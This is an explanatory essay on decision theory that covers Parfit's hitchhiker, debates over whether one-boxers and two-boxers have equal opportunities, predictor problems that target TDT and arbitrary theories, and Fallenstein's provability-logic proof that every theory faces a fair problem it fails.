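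In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the reward is $100. The driver wants to make $80 and avoids passengers who would cost him $20. He has no opinion about rationality and no wish to reward virtue. Yudkowsky takes this to show that rewards for predicted choices need not be an arbitrary invention of philosophers, because they arise whenever people pursuing their own ends try to foresee what others will do.

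A CDT agent would refuse to pay once home, because paying would then have no good effects. The driver predicts this and leaves it in the desert. An EDT agent would refuse too, because it would already know that the driver had rescued it, and refusing would no longer be evidence that he would leave it there. EDT therefore does no better than CDT in Parfit's hitchhiker, even though it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares report that FDT agents do better than both.

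Real drivers cannot read faces perfectly, but Yudkowsky thinks a faint blush is enough to make CDT's calculation wrong. Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to you and that the driver takes whoever he expects to pay, judging correctly with probability p:

- If you would pay: p × $999,900
- If you would refuse: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Being a payer is better for you if p is above about 50.0025%. This assumes that the driver acts on even a weak guess. A driver who spends $20 for a chance of $100 profits on average from anyone who is more than 20% likely to pay. A slight blush will seldom move his estimate across that line, and when it doesn't, you gain nothing by being a payer. Yudkowsky's point holds wherever a disposition has some influence on how others act, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

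Causal theorists can also appeal to reputation. A CDT agent will pay if other drivers will hear about it, and will one-box today if that makes Omega more likely to fill the box tomorrow. Yudkowsky agrees, provided that others judge the agent by its past acts alone. If they also reason about what it will do next, this incentive can disappear. In a Newcomb's problem that lasts exactly five rounds, for example, the CDT agent takes both boxes on the fifth because it has no future rounds to protect, and Omega foresees this. One-boxing on the fourth round then gains nothing, so the agent takes both boxes there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

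The hitchhiker problem is not purely decision-determined, because some people blush more than others for the same choice, and some sincerely believe that they will pay and then don't. Yudkowsky calls such real cases "decision-contaminated", and the Gloria argument doesn't cover them because it needs a pure case. The example answers the complaint that nobody meets a Newcomb predictor, but it doesn't settle whether you should hand over the $100 once you are home. A causal theorist can agree that being trustworthy benefits you and still say that the payment itself is a mistake.

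### Do one-boxers and two-boxers have equal opportunities?

Academic philosophers have mostly treated the dispute as a question about opportunity. Lewis's two-boxers say they did as well as they could with what Omega left them. Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), defends them with a variant called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and always one-boxes, while Green has green eyes and always two-boxes. Blue gets far richer because of her eye color, even though she gives up $1,000 each time by one-boxing.

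Wells argues that Newcomb's problem is similar. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain and fills the box if the agent has a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers then get rich because they have the property, just as Blue gets rich because of her eyes.

By Yudkowsky's test, though, Bluecomb is like the smoking lesion, since a green-eyed one-boxer gets nothing. The scan case resembles Bluecomb only if someone can have the scanned property and still two-box, in which case the predictor pays them anyway. If the property is just the brain state of being about to one-box, the comparison with eye colour is much weaker. Wells would say that this makes no difference, because the agent can't control the scan's result either way.

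He still allows that wealth can sometimes reveal rationality. For example, suppose a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on a fair coin, and an agent can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Agents who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Both groups face the same odds, so the difference is due only to their choices.

Wells then adds a predictor to this game so that EDT and CDT agents part ways while the coin still decides what is in the box. The predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy and sets a light:

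- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "take it free", the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is "buy", the light is off.
- Otherwise the predictor tosses another fair coin to set the light.

The agent may look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent has seen that the light is on. The agent reasons that if it buys the box, the predictor foresaw this and would have left the light off if the box held an invoice. The box must therefore hold the cheque, and the agent gains $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free, the chance of the cheque is only two in three, so the expected gain is $2,667. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

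| What the agent knows | Average if it takes the box free | Average if it buys |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| The light is off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |
| It has not looked | $1,000 | −$2,000 |

An EDT agent will buy no matter which light it sees. It foresees this before looking and would rather take the box free, so it pays $2,000 to keep itself from looking and loses $1,000 a game on average. A CDT agent looks without paying, takes the box free under either light, and gains $1,000 a game on average.

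A defender of EDT could say that its followers lose only because they cannot bind themselves to a plan, and that if they could, they would look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that CDT agents in his game cannot bind themselves either, so this inability can't explain why EDT agents do worse.

His case counts against EDT in particular and does little to support two-boxing. The coin determines what is in the box independently of the agent, so buying always wastes $3,000. Gloria compares whole plans, so she would decline the fee and take the box for free whichever light is on. She would earn the same $1,000 as the CDT agent here and would still one-box in Newcomb's problem.

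In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Arif Ahmed denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which EDT's followers end up poorer than CDT's despite having the same opportunities. He finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example, and EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. As he acknowledges, they typically have better opportunities too, so these results can't show that EDT is the better theory by Wells's standard. Ahmed also gives a separate case in which both groups have the same opportunities and CDT's followers end up worse off.

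A year earlier, *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) attacked the claim that two-boxers have no opportunity to get the million. Ahmed starts from a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. In the example, Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones cannot decide to vote for McCain unless a certain brain pattern appears a few seconds earlier, and if the chip detects that pattern, Black will make him vote for Obama. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, so Black never acts. Advocates of these examples hold that Jones still had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

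Ahmed changes the buttons so that M does nothing and O pays $1,000. Jones still cannot decide to press M unless the pattern appears first. If it does, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an additional $1,000,000. Jones presses O, the pattern never appears, and he leaves with $1,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing O is two-boxing. Black stood ready to make sure that nobody pressed M without getting the million, so, by the reasoning of the voting case, Jones had no opportunity to press M without getting it. But nobody was preventing him from pressing M, so Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

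The argument is explicitly conditional. Two-boxers can escape it by holding that Jones could have voted for McCain. They might also say that Jones could not have pressed M without the brain pattern, an objection that Ahmed discusses and rejects. Either way, they need a view about what people are able to do, which the payoff table doesn't provide.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* gives causal decision theorists a different measure of success. In its dialogue, Chloe, a two-boxer, tries and fails to find a fair long run in which to compare herself with Erica, a one-boxer. She then compares how much of the available money each of them takes. If Newcomb predictions are 90% reliable, one-boxers have an average of $901,000 available and take $900,000, while two-boxers have an average of $101,000 available and take all of it. Chloe concludes that rational people create wealth by their choices,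 however much or little they start with.

Erica suggests measuring how much each player's fortune grows instead. Chloe answers that Omega could have paid the million into Erica's bank account the day before. Erica's fortune would then not grow when she turned down the $1,000, even though nothing that matters about the game would have changed.

Gallow uses two envelopes to show a drawback of Chloe's measure. Envelope Y holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is 90% reliable, people who take X average $10 and people who take Y get $20. But Y-takers would have averaged $90 by taking X, so they give up $70 on average, while X-takers give up only $10. Chloe therefore takes X and again ends up poorer than Erica. She accepts this because she thinks some situations leave people poorer for being rational.

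By the end, Erica and Chloe agree on nearly everything. Both accept that one-boxers end up richer on average, and that anyone who could choose a type before the prediction should choose to be a one-boxer. They also agree that one-boxing does not cause the million to be there and that, with the contents fixed, two-boxing brings in $1,000 more. They still disagree about whether a one-boxer should get credit for the full box. Chloe says no, because the money was there before Erica chose. Erica says yes, because leaving the $1,000 is evidence that the million is there, and she thinks that is enough. An FDT agent also says yes, but because Omega's forecast and the agent's act are outputs of the same function.

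Some two-boxers don't rely on the column-by-column argument from the payoff table. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the general principle behind it and defend two-boxing by connecting rational choice with guidance and with getting the most actual value. But anyone who compares the players' opportunities must first decide whether the contents of the box are part of the opportunity or part of the choice. If they are part of the opportunity, Omega treated Rachel roughly as the hostile predictor treated Quenya. If they are part of the choice, the two cases differ, because Rachel could have had the million by being someone who one-boxes, while no choice would have got it for Quenya.

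## Can a predictor punish a theory while judging only choices?

The predictor that hates Quenya has to find out which theory she runs, but Omega doesn't need to know. It can pick a decision theory in advance, simulate an agent that runs it, and fill the boxes according to what the simulated agent does. Everyone who enters afterwards finds the same boxes and keeps the contents of the ones they take. Followers of the simulated theory can still end up poorer than everyone else. drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives two examples, both aimed at TDT.

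### Newcomb's problem with a fixed simulation

Problem 1 uses the boxes from Newcomb's problem. Omega announces that, before the agent came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxed and left it empty if that agent two-boxed. The transparent box holds $1,000 either way.

```
def problem_1(agent):
    simulated = tdt_agent("Problem 1")   # the same program for every player
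    if simulated == "one-box":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    choice = agent("Problem 1")          # the real choice
    if choice == "one-box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The important change from the listing for Newcomb's problem is that the first call now runs `tdt_agent` whoever is playing. If the player is that same TDT agent, the change makes no difference. Both calls run the same program on the same input, so the agent can prove that its choice will match the simulated one. It would therefore get $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing, so it one-boxes.

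Any other agent can follow this reasoning, conclude that the simulated agent one-boxed, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. A CDT agent doesn't need to work out what is in the opaque box, because it would take both boxes anyway.

The gap is only $1,000 because that is all the transparent box holds. If it held A dollars instead, with A below $1,000,000, a TDT agent would still one-box, since two-boxing would bring it only A. Everyone else would get $1,000,000 + A. With A at $999,999, the TDT agent gets $1,000,000 and the others get $1,999,999, almost twice as much. If A is above $1,000,000, the TDT agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty for everyone and no other agent gets more than the TDT agent does.

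A TDT agent gains nothing by copying CDT. If TDT recommended two-boxing here, the simulated agent would also two-box, and TDT agents would get $1,000. Everyone else would get $1,000 too, because the other players get more only if the simulated agent one-boxes.

For the same reason, Problem 1 doesn't disadvantage a theory that two-boxes. If Omega simulates a CDT agent, the opaque box stays empty. Every player who takes both boxes, including a CDT agent, then gets only $1,000, and no player can get more.

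### Ten boxes and one prize

Problem 2 doesn't depend on a preference for one-boxing. Omega presents boxes numbered 1 to 10, and the agent must take exactly one. Omega has run many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and has put $1,000,000 in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tie, Omega puts the money in the one with the lowest number.

Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the probabilities with which a TDT agent takes each box. They add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10. The prize is in the box with the smallest probability, and the real TDT agent takes that box with that probability. Its chance of winning is therefore at most 10%, and it reaches 10% only by taking all ten boxes with equal probability. With N boxes, the limit is 1/N.

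A TDT agent therefore picks a box at random and wins $100,000 on average. Because it is equally likely to pick any of the ten boxes, they all tie, and the prize is in box 1. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1, which guarantees it $1,000,000. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's average falls to $1,000, while other agents still win the full prize.

The tie-breaking rule lets the other agents win for certain. If Omega broke ties at random, the prize would be equally likely to be in any box, and no player could have more than a 10% chance of finding it. A commenter defending the problem granted that the choice of rule is partly arbitrary, but insisted that it must be deterministic so that an agent outside the simulation can calculate where the prize is.

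Omega also has to recognise a tie. A commenter pointed out that if Omega can only run the TDT agent repeatedly and count its choices, ten equally likely boxes will almost never come out exactly even. Chance would then decide which box gets the prize, and nobody could calculate which one. drnickbone suggested two fixes. Omega could analyse the program and prove that the probabilities are equal, although there may be no easy proof if the program keeps drawing more random numbers depending on the earlier ones. Omega could also count boxes as tied when a billion runs show no significant difference between them, but a TDT agent might then favour box 1 by an amount too small for Omega to notice and win very slightly more than 10% of the time.

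Whether a problem punishes a particular theory can depend on whom Omega simulates. In another commenter's example, Omega simulates the actual player and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulation didn't take. A player who always gives the same answer gets nothing, whatever its theory, while a player who tosses a coin that Omega can't foresee gets $50 on average. This problem disadvantages everyone, whereas Problem 2 disadvantages only followers of the theory that Omega chose to simulate.

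The ten-box argument doesn't depend on how TDT works. One reader of the post replaced TDT with an arbitrary theory, XDT, and reached the same result. An XDT agent has at most a 10% chance of finding the prize, while a different agent with enough computing power can find it by simulating the XDT agent. The second agent doesn't loop forever, because the XDT agent isn't trying to simulate it in return. The reader asked whether this rules out a best decision theory. Later work addressed that question with a formal proof.

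### A coin decides whom Omega simulates

One complaint about these problems is that Omega only simulates TDT agents. Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* discuss a variant of Problem 1 that removes this asymmetry between TDT and CDT. Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. As before, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent one-boxed and nothing if it two-boxed. The player doesn't learn how the coin landed.

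A TDT agent's choice matches the simulated choice half the time, so one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 to it. Two-boxing is worth $1,000, so it one-boxes. The CDT agent and the simulated CDT agent both two-box.

| | Omega simulated TDT | Omega simulated CDT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT agent, who one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| CDT agent, who two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

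CDT agents come out ahead, even though Omega is equally likely to simulate either theory. One comment gives the CDT agent's average as $500,500, which is too low because a two-boxer collects the extra $1,000 however the coin lands.

A commenter denied that this counts as a success for CDT, and compared what each theory's followers would earn under each pair of recommendations. If both theories recommended one-boxing, all agents would get $1,000,000. If both recommended two-boxing, all would get $1,000. If the theories disagreed, the one-boxers would average $500,000 and the two-boxers $501,000. So a theory's followers average $499,000 more if it recommends one-boxing, whatever the other theory recommends.

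On this accounting, CDT's recommendation costs its own followers $499,000 and TDT's followers $500,000, so CDT's followers finish first only because TDT's followers lose $1,000 more. A causal decision theorist would reject the accounting, since no player can change what a theory recommends or what Omega has already put in the box. But the comparison does show that players can do better than everyone else and still do worse than they would have if their own theory had recommended a different choice, which doesn't happen in simpler problems.

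### Skalse's schema for any theory

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) defines a problem called DP(XDT) for any decision theory XDT. The problem targets XDT without simulating an agent. The agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either one but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and holds $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows all this.

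Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act. That leaves three cases, and in each he describes a rival theory, YDT, whose followers do better.

| What XDT permits | Opaque box | A follower of XDT gets | YDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box, for $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | Transparent box, for $1,000 |
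| Either box | Empty | $0 or $1,000 | Transparent box, for $1,000 |

If XDT permits only one box, YDT recommends the other and earns $1,000 more. If XDT permits both boxes, it may also allow an agent to choose between them at random. Suppose a follower of XDT takes the opaque box with probability p. That box is empty, so the follower earns (1 − p) × $1,000 on average. A follower of YDT always gets $1,000, which is more unless p is zero.

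A follower of XDT who always takes the transparent box therefore ties with YDT. (Skalse describes this follower as taking an opaque box with $2,000 in it, which conflicts with his rule that the box is empty whenever XDT permits taking it.) Skalse's objection to XDT still holds despite the tie, because he disputes the claim that following XDT guarantees an agent will do at least as well as anyone else, and an agent here can follow XDT exactly and get nothing.

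A defender of XDT could adopt a stricter theory, XDT+, which agrees with XDT everywhere except in DP(XDT), where it permits only the transparent box. Nobody does better in that problem than a follower of XDT+. But XDT+ faces its own problem, DP(XDT+), in which the contents of the opaque box depend on what XDT+ permits. Each further repair creates another theory with its own problem. If a theory's advice varies with an agent's initial beliefs, the designer can specify those beliefs too, and fill the box according to what the theory permits someone who holds them.

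EDT and FDT fail in different ways. An EDT agent in DP(EDT) treats taking the opaque box as evidence that EDT permits that choice, and therefore that the box is empty. An FDT agent in DP(FDT) considers what would happen if its decision function returned "opaque" and concludes that the box would be empty. Both agents take the transparent box and get $1,000, although the opaque box contains $2,000.

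CDT has more trouble. A CDT agent in DP(CDT) prefers the opaque box if it thinks the box is more than 50% likely to be full. But CDT then permits it to take the opaque box, so the box is empty. If the agent thinks the box is less than 50% likely to be full, CDT permits only the transparent box, and the opaque box contains the $2,000. At exactly 50%, CDT permits either box, so the opaque one is empty again. An agent that knew what CDT permits would know what the opaque box held, and would then have reason to do whatever CDT didn't permit.

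Skalse assumes that a theory always permits at least one choice, but he notes that Richard Jeffrey's ratificationism doesn't. It permits only choices that still look best when the agent supposes it has decided on them, and in some problems no choice meets that condition. A theory that permits nothing falls outside the three cases, but it leaves the agent without an answer.

### Why the usual test of fairness lets these problems through

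Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every way of imagining alternative choices has its own notion of when one act dominates another, so dominance can't serve as a neutral test between theories. They prefer to judge theories by how much utility their followers tend to achieve. By that standard, losses to these predictors count against the targeted theory unless the problems are somehow unfair.

These problems are fair by the tests that drnickbone and Yudkowsky propose, because only the player's choice affects what the player gets. In Problem 1, everyone who one-boxes gets $1,000,000 and everyone who two-boxes gets $1,001,000. The function `problem_1` calls the player once, to get the real choice, and never reads the player's code.

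In Discrimination, a TDT agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000,000 less than a CDT agent that does the same. In Problem 1, by contrast, a TDT agent that took both boxes because its hand slipped would get the full $1,001,000.

Omega doesn't need to know anything about the player. It could run its simulation, fill the boxes and leave before anyone had chosen the player. Newcomb's problem requires a good forecast of what a particular person will choose, and some critics reject it because they think such forecasts are impossible. As Skalse points out, DP(XDT) requires only that someone can compute what XDT permits. That must presumably be possible for an agent to use XDT.

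The causal theorists' reply to Newcomb's problem also fails here. Joyce's Rachel could say that no choice open to her would have got her the million. A follower of XDT who takes the transparent box in DP(XDT) can't say this, because the $2,000 is in the opaque box and taking that box would have got it. Skalse stresses that the state of the boxes and the effects of each act are identical for every agent who faces the problem. The problem can also be won, since a better choice is available and followers of YDT make it.

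In Problem 1, a TDT agent can offer a defence that sounds like Rachel's, which is that if it had been the sort of agent to take both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty. But Rachel's defence was about what her act could cause, and by that standard the TDT agent gave up $1,000. One-boxers ask causal theorists why they aren't rich, and here causal theorists can ask them the same question. drnickbone notes that it would be awkward for one-boxers to answer that Omega rewards irrationality, since causal theorists say exactly that about Newcomb's problem.

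The targeted problems also challenge Yudkowsky's argument about Gloria, who looks up the average payoff for each choice in a correct table and picks the largest. Suppose Gloria is the target in Skalse's problem. If she takes the transparent box, the correct table lists $1,000 for that box and $2,000 for the opaque one. If she takes the opaque box, the table lists $1,000 for the transparent box and $0 for the opaque one. Randomising doesn't help, because any chance of her taking the opaque box empties it. Whatever she does, the resulting table lists a better choice. The payoffs depend on nothing about the player except the choice, so the problem is decision-determined, yet Gloria can't avoid being beaten in it. The argument for her success assumed that the table was fixed before she consulted it.

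Several commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* still thought that Problem 1 amounted to Discrimination. One argued that the players don't face the same problem, because everyone except a TDT agent can tell that Omega didn't simulate them. The TDT agent lacks this information because of the theory it runs, not because of any decision it makes. Another commenter agreed that this is unfair, but said that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't capture this kind of unfairness. Skalse likewise considers whether agents who draw different conclusions from the same boxes face the same decision problem. The objection is a reason to look for a better definition of fairness, since the existing one depends only on payoffs.

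### Does Omega lie to the simulated agent?

Omega tells the player that it has already simulated "this problem". If the simulated agent heard the same announcement, it was either true or false. If it was true, Omega must have run another simulation before that one, and so on without end. If it was false, Omega lies to its simulations, so a player who might be a simulation has no reason to trust Omega. A player who knew they were real would know something the simulated agent didn't, and the two might choose differently.

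Omega can solve this by rewording the announcement so that it is true for every listener, simulated or real. It can begin by saying that the listener may be one of its simulations, and then describe what happens if the listener is not. It can also say that the boxes hold what they would hold if it had presented the problem to a TDT agent. A TDT agent still one-boxes, because its reasoning doesn't depend on knowing that it is the real player.

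One commenter suggested that TDT wins if the simulated agent's reward counts, because the simulated and real TDT agents would get $1,000,000 each, which together beats a CDT agent's $1,001,000. Omega can avoid this by stopping the simulation as soon as the agent has chosen and announcing that only the real player will keep any money. If each agent knew whether it was simulated, and the simulated one cared about the real player's winnings, the simulated agent would one-box so that the real one could safely take both boxes. But neither agent can tell from the reworded announcement which one it is.

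The honest wording is a bigger problem for the variant with the coin. Omega sometimes simulates a CDT agent there, so a CDT agent can't dismiss the warning that it may be simulated. Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem then applies, since a simulated agent that one-boxes causes the real player's box to be full. Let s be the agent's probability that it is simulated, and suppose it cares only about the real player's winnings. One-boxing gains s × $1,000,000 and gives up (1 − s) × $1,000, so a CDT agent should one-box if s is above about 0.1%. If every CDT agent does so, agents following either theory earn $1,000,000 and CDT's lead disappears. The averages of $500,000 and $501,000 are correct only for CDT agents who are certain they are making the real choice.

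### Does the simulation finish?

The simulated agent chooses before opening its boxes, so Omega doesn't have to fill them and needs no second simulation inside the first. In the listing, `tdt_agent("Problem 1")` returns an answer as long as the TDT agent's own program does, and that program can reach its answer by proving things about its output without running Omega. One commenter worried that nobody had specified TDT precisely enough to show that such a program would halt. Another replied that exact versions of UDT had been proven to halt and answer Problem 1 correctly.

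Problem 2 is harder to analyze if Omega simulates a CDT agent. The agent tries to work out which box holds the prize and take it, but the prize is in the box it is least likely to take, so any conclusion it reaches makes itself false. If the agent never stops calculating, it takes each of the ten boxes with probability zero, and Omega breaks the tie by putting the prize in box 1. An agent that noticed this would take box 1, but then the simulated agent would too, and the prize would be in another box. drnickbone tried several accounts of what CDT would do here without settling on one.

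One remedy from the discussion is to consider only programs that give their best answer so far whenever they are interrupted. With a fixed time limit, such a program always answers, and Omega can simulate it with the same limit. This makes the problem well defined, but the target is now a particular program with a particular time limit. Two programs that both follow CDT may give different answers if their limits differ.

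### Which program is "the TDT agent"?

The same question arises for TDT. Programmers could implement the theory in many ways, so drnickbone asks whether Omega's claim to have simulated "an agent running TDT" is too ambiguous to define a problem. Omega could remove the ambiguity by publishing the source code it had simulated. Problem 1 would then target that program, and other versions of TDT might do better if they could distinguish themselves from it. But Omega could still build a similar problem around the code of any other version.

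It is hard to say which agents count as different from the simulated one, because a TDT agent treats its choice as settling the output of any computation it can prove equivalent to its own, even if that computation isn't an exact copy. A commenter imagined a version of TDT that first converts every dollar amount into yen. It should be able to prove that its answers always match those of the simulated agent, so it would one-box and get the same $1,000,000. Another version might behave differently from ordinary TDT only when a walrus is nearby. The two programs aren't equivalent in general, but they make the same choice when there is no walrus. To treat the choices as linked, the agent would have to prove that they must agree on this problem without first proving what either choice is, and the commenter expected this to be extremely hard in general.

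Skalse's schema avoids this difficulty. The contents of the opaque box depend on what XDT permits, so two agents that follow XDT face the same box and the same restriction even if their code is entirely different. But the schema works only if XDT's verdict is definite. For DP(FDT), FDT's defenders would have to settle what depends on the agent's decision function before anyone could fill the box.

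## Is it provable that every decision theory has a problem it fails?

Skalse assumed that a theory gives a definite verdict on the problem built against it, and drnickbone's argument was informal. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem by defining "decision theory" and "decision problem" so that each theory has exactly one result on each problem. Under these definitions, every theory has a fair problem on which a simple rival beats it. Fallenstein also proved that on any fair problem, a version of UDT that starts from the right mathematical axioms gets the best outcome available, which at first seems to contradict the other theorem.

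### A logic of provability

The definitions use provability logic, which investigates what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. The theory used here is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can also prove facts about what programs do.

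Provability logic has the usual symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔), along with ⊤ for a true sentence and ⊥ for a false one. It adds one operator, the box, and □p means that p has a proof in PA.

□⊥ means that PA proves a falsehood, and so is inconsistent. ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Boxes can be nested, so □¬□⊥ means that PA proves its own consistency. Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. In that case, ¬□⊥ is true but has no proof in PA.

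The rules of this logic are called GL, after Gödel and Martin Löb. As *A primer on provability logic* explains, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form, so we can learn what GL proves by reasoning about PA. A computer can also check whether GL proves a given formula, though long formulas may take a very long time. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had already used this logic for its proof-seeking programs, which never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

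### Fixed points

An agent that reasons about a world containing itself needs sentences that refer to themselves. An equation defining such a sentence can fail to determine it, either because no sentence satisfies the equation, as with p ↔ ¬p (the liar paradox), or because every sentence does, as with p ↔ p.

The fixed point theorem gives a condition under which such equations always have a solution. If p appears only inside boxes in a formula F(p), then there is a sentence H, called a fixed point of F, for which GL proves H ↔ F(H). Any two fixed points of F are provably equivalent, so the equation has essentially one solution.

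| Equation | Meaning of p | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | "I am provable" | ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | "I am not provable" | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | "My negation is provable" | □⊥ |

The solution to the first equation follows from Löb's 1955 theorem that if PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

Vladimir Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* represents choices as fixed points. In its simplest example, A means that the agent acts, and B means that it gets the outcome it wants. The agent follows the rule A ↔ □(A → B), so it acts exactly when PA proves that acting implies B. If B happens exactly when the agent acts, then B is the same sentence as A, the implication is trivially provable, and the agent acts. If B happens exactly when the agent does not act, the rule reduces to A ↔ □¬A. The solution is □⊥, which is false, so the agent does not act. The agent gets B in both cases,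 although nothing in the formulas represents causation.

### Agents, universes, problems and theories

Fallenstein's definitions treat all four as sequences of formulas.

| Object | Formulas | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with m actions | A₁, …, Aₘ | Aᵢ is true if the agent takes action i |
| Universe with n outcomes | U₁, …, Uₙ | Uⱼ is true if outcome j occurs, with outcome 1 the best |
| Decision problem | P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a) | A universe with a blank, a, for the agent |
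| Decision theory | T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u) | An agent with a blank, u, for the universe |

The blank a is short for a₁, …, aₘ, and u is short for u₁, …, uₙ. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each sequence is true, so that an agent always takes exactly one action and exactly one outcome occurs.

Newcomb's problem can be written in this notation with one-boxing as action 1 and two-boxing as action 2. A deterministic agent can get only $1,000,000 or $1,000, so the whole problem is P₁(a) = a₁ and P₂(a) = a₂.

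A decision problem may use its blank anywhere, but a decision theory may use its blank only inside boxes. This restriction keeps the agent from running Omega, since Omega may be running the agent. The program `peeker` failed because it tried to run Omega while Omega was running it. In this logic, the agent can still reason about Omega's code by using statements about what PA can prove about the universe.

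This restriction also guarantees a result. To find out what theory T does on problem P, we put the problem into the theory's blank and the resulting agent into the problem's blank:

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)) for each action i

P appears only inside boxes in the theory's formulas, so A does too. A version of the fixed point theorem for several equations then provides a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. T therefore has one definite action on P, and the formulas P(A) give its outcome, without any need to check whether a simulation will finish.

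### Fair problems

Fallenstein calls a problem fair if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. As a formula, this is

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

where a ↔ b means that agents a and b take the same action, and P(a) ↔ P(b) means that they get the same outcome. If GL proves the formula, the problem is provably extensional.

Any problem that uses its blank only outside □ passes this test, as does the version of Newcomb's problem above. A problem can fail if an agent's outcome depends on what PA proves about the agent. Suppose Omega gives the best outcome to agents that provably press a button, so that P₁(a) = □a₁. One agent always presses the button. Another presses it if PA is consistent and otherwise leaves it alone. Both agents press the button, since PA is consistent, but PA can prove this only about the first, so Omega gives them different outcomes for the same act.

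### A problem that targets any theory

Let T be any theory in this framework, with at least two actions and two outcomes to deal with. Omega works out which action T takes on the problem that Omega is about to set. It gives the best outcome to agents that do something else and the second-best outcome to agents that do the same. (Fallenstein calls such targeted problems "evil".) If B is the sequence of formulas for T's action, the problem is:

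- P₁(a) = ¬(a ↔ B)
- P₂(a) = (a ↔ B)
- Pⱼ(a) = ⊥ for any worse outcome

The definition looks circular, because B is T's action on a problem that mentions B. But when T is the player, its action has to match B, so the second-best outcome is certain whatever B turns out to be. We can therefore define B as T's response to a universe in which outcome 2 is certain:

Bᵢ = Tᵢ(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥)

Fallenstein obtains B from the fixed point theorem instead, which gives an equivalent result. The proof then takes four steps:

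1. The problem is provably extensional. B is already filled in, and the blank a appears only outside boxes.
2. B really is T's action on P. If we put B into the problem's blank, P₁ becomes ¬(B ↔ B), which is false, and P₂ becomes B ↔ B, which is true. T's response to P(B) is therefore its response to (⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥), which is B. This makes B a solution of the equation that defines T's action, and there is only one solution.
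3. T gets the second-best outcome, because B matches B.
4. Some other theory gets the best outcome. Exactly one of B₁, …, Bₘ is true, so T takes one particular action. Consider a constant rule that always takes a different action, whatever universe it is in. Its action doesn't match B, so it gets outcome 1.

The constant rule counts as a decision theory because it has no blank outside a box. It would be a terrible guide in other problems, and it fails a problem targeted at it, which rewards every action except the one it always takes. The theorem shows that no theory in the framework does as well as every rival on every fair problem, not that the constant rule is better than T.

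### What modal UDT does on its own targeted problem

Slepnev's modal UDT is a version of UDT that fits these definitions. It starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that provably leads there. If it finds none, it moves on to the next-best outcome:

```
def modal_udt():
    for j in outcomes:          # best first
        for i in actions:
            if PA_proves("if I take action i, outcome j occurs"):
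                return i
    return 1                    # default action
```

Soares and Fallenstein demonstrate a closely related algorithm on a blackmail problem. A researcher who has an agent's source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent would pay. The agent's best outcome is to lose nothing, so the algorithm first searches for a proof that some action leads to that outcome. It finds no such proof for paying, because the researcher would attack an agent that pays, but it finds one for refusing, so the agent refuses.

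Searching for implications can mislead, because a false statement implies everything. If Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that an agent won't take some action, it also proves that taking it would lead to the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a program that always returns "Low". If the algorithm analyses this program from outside, it may report that "Med" would have produced the best result, even though "High" would have.

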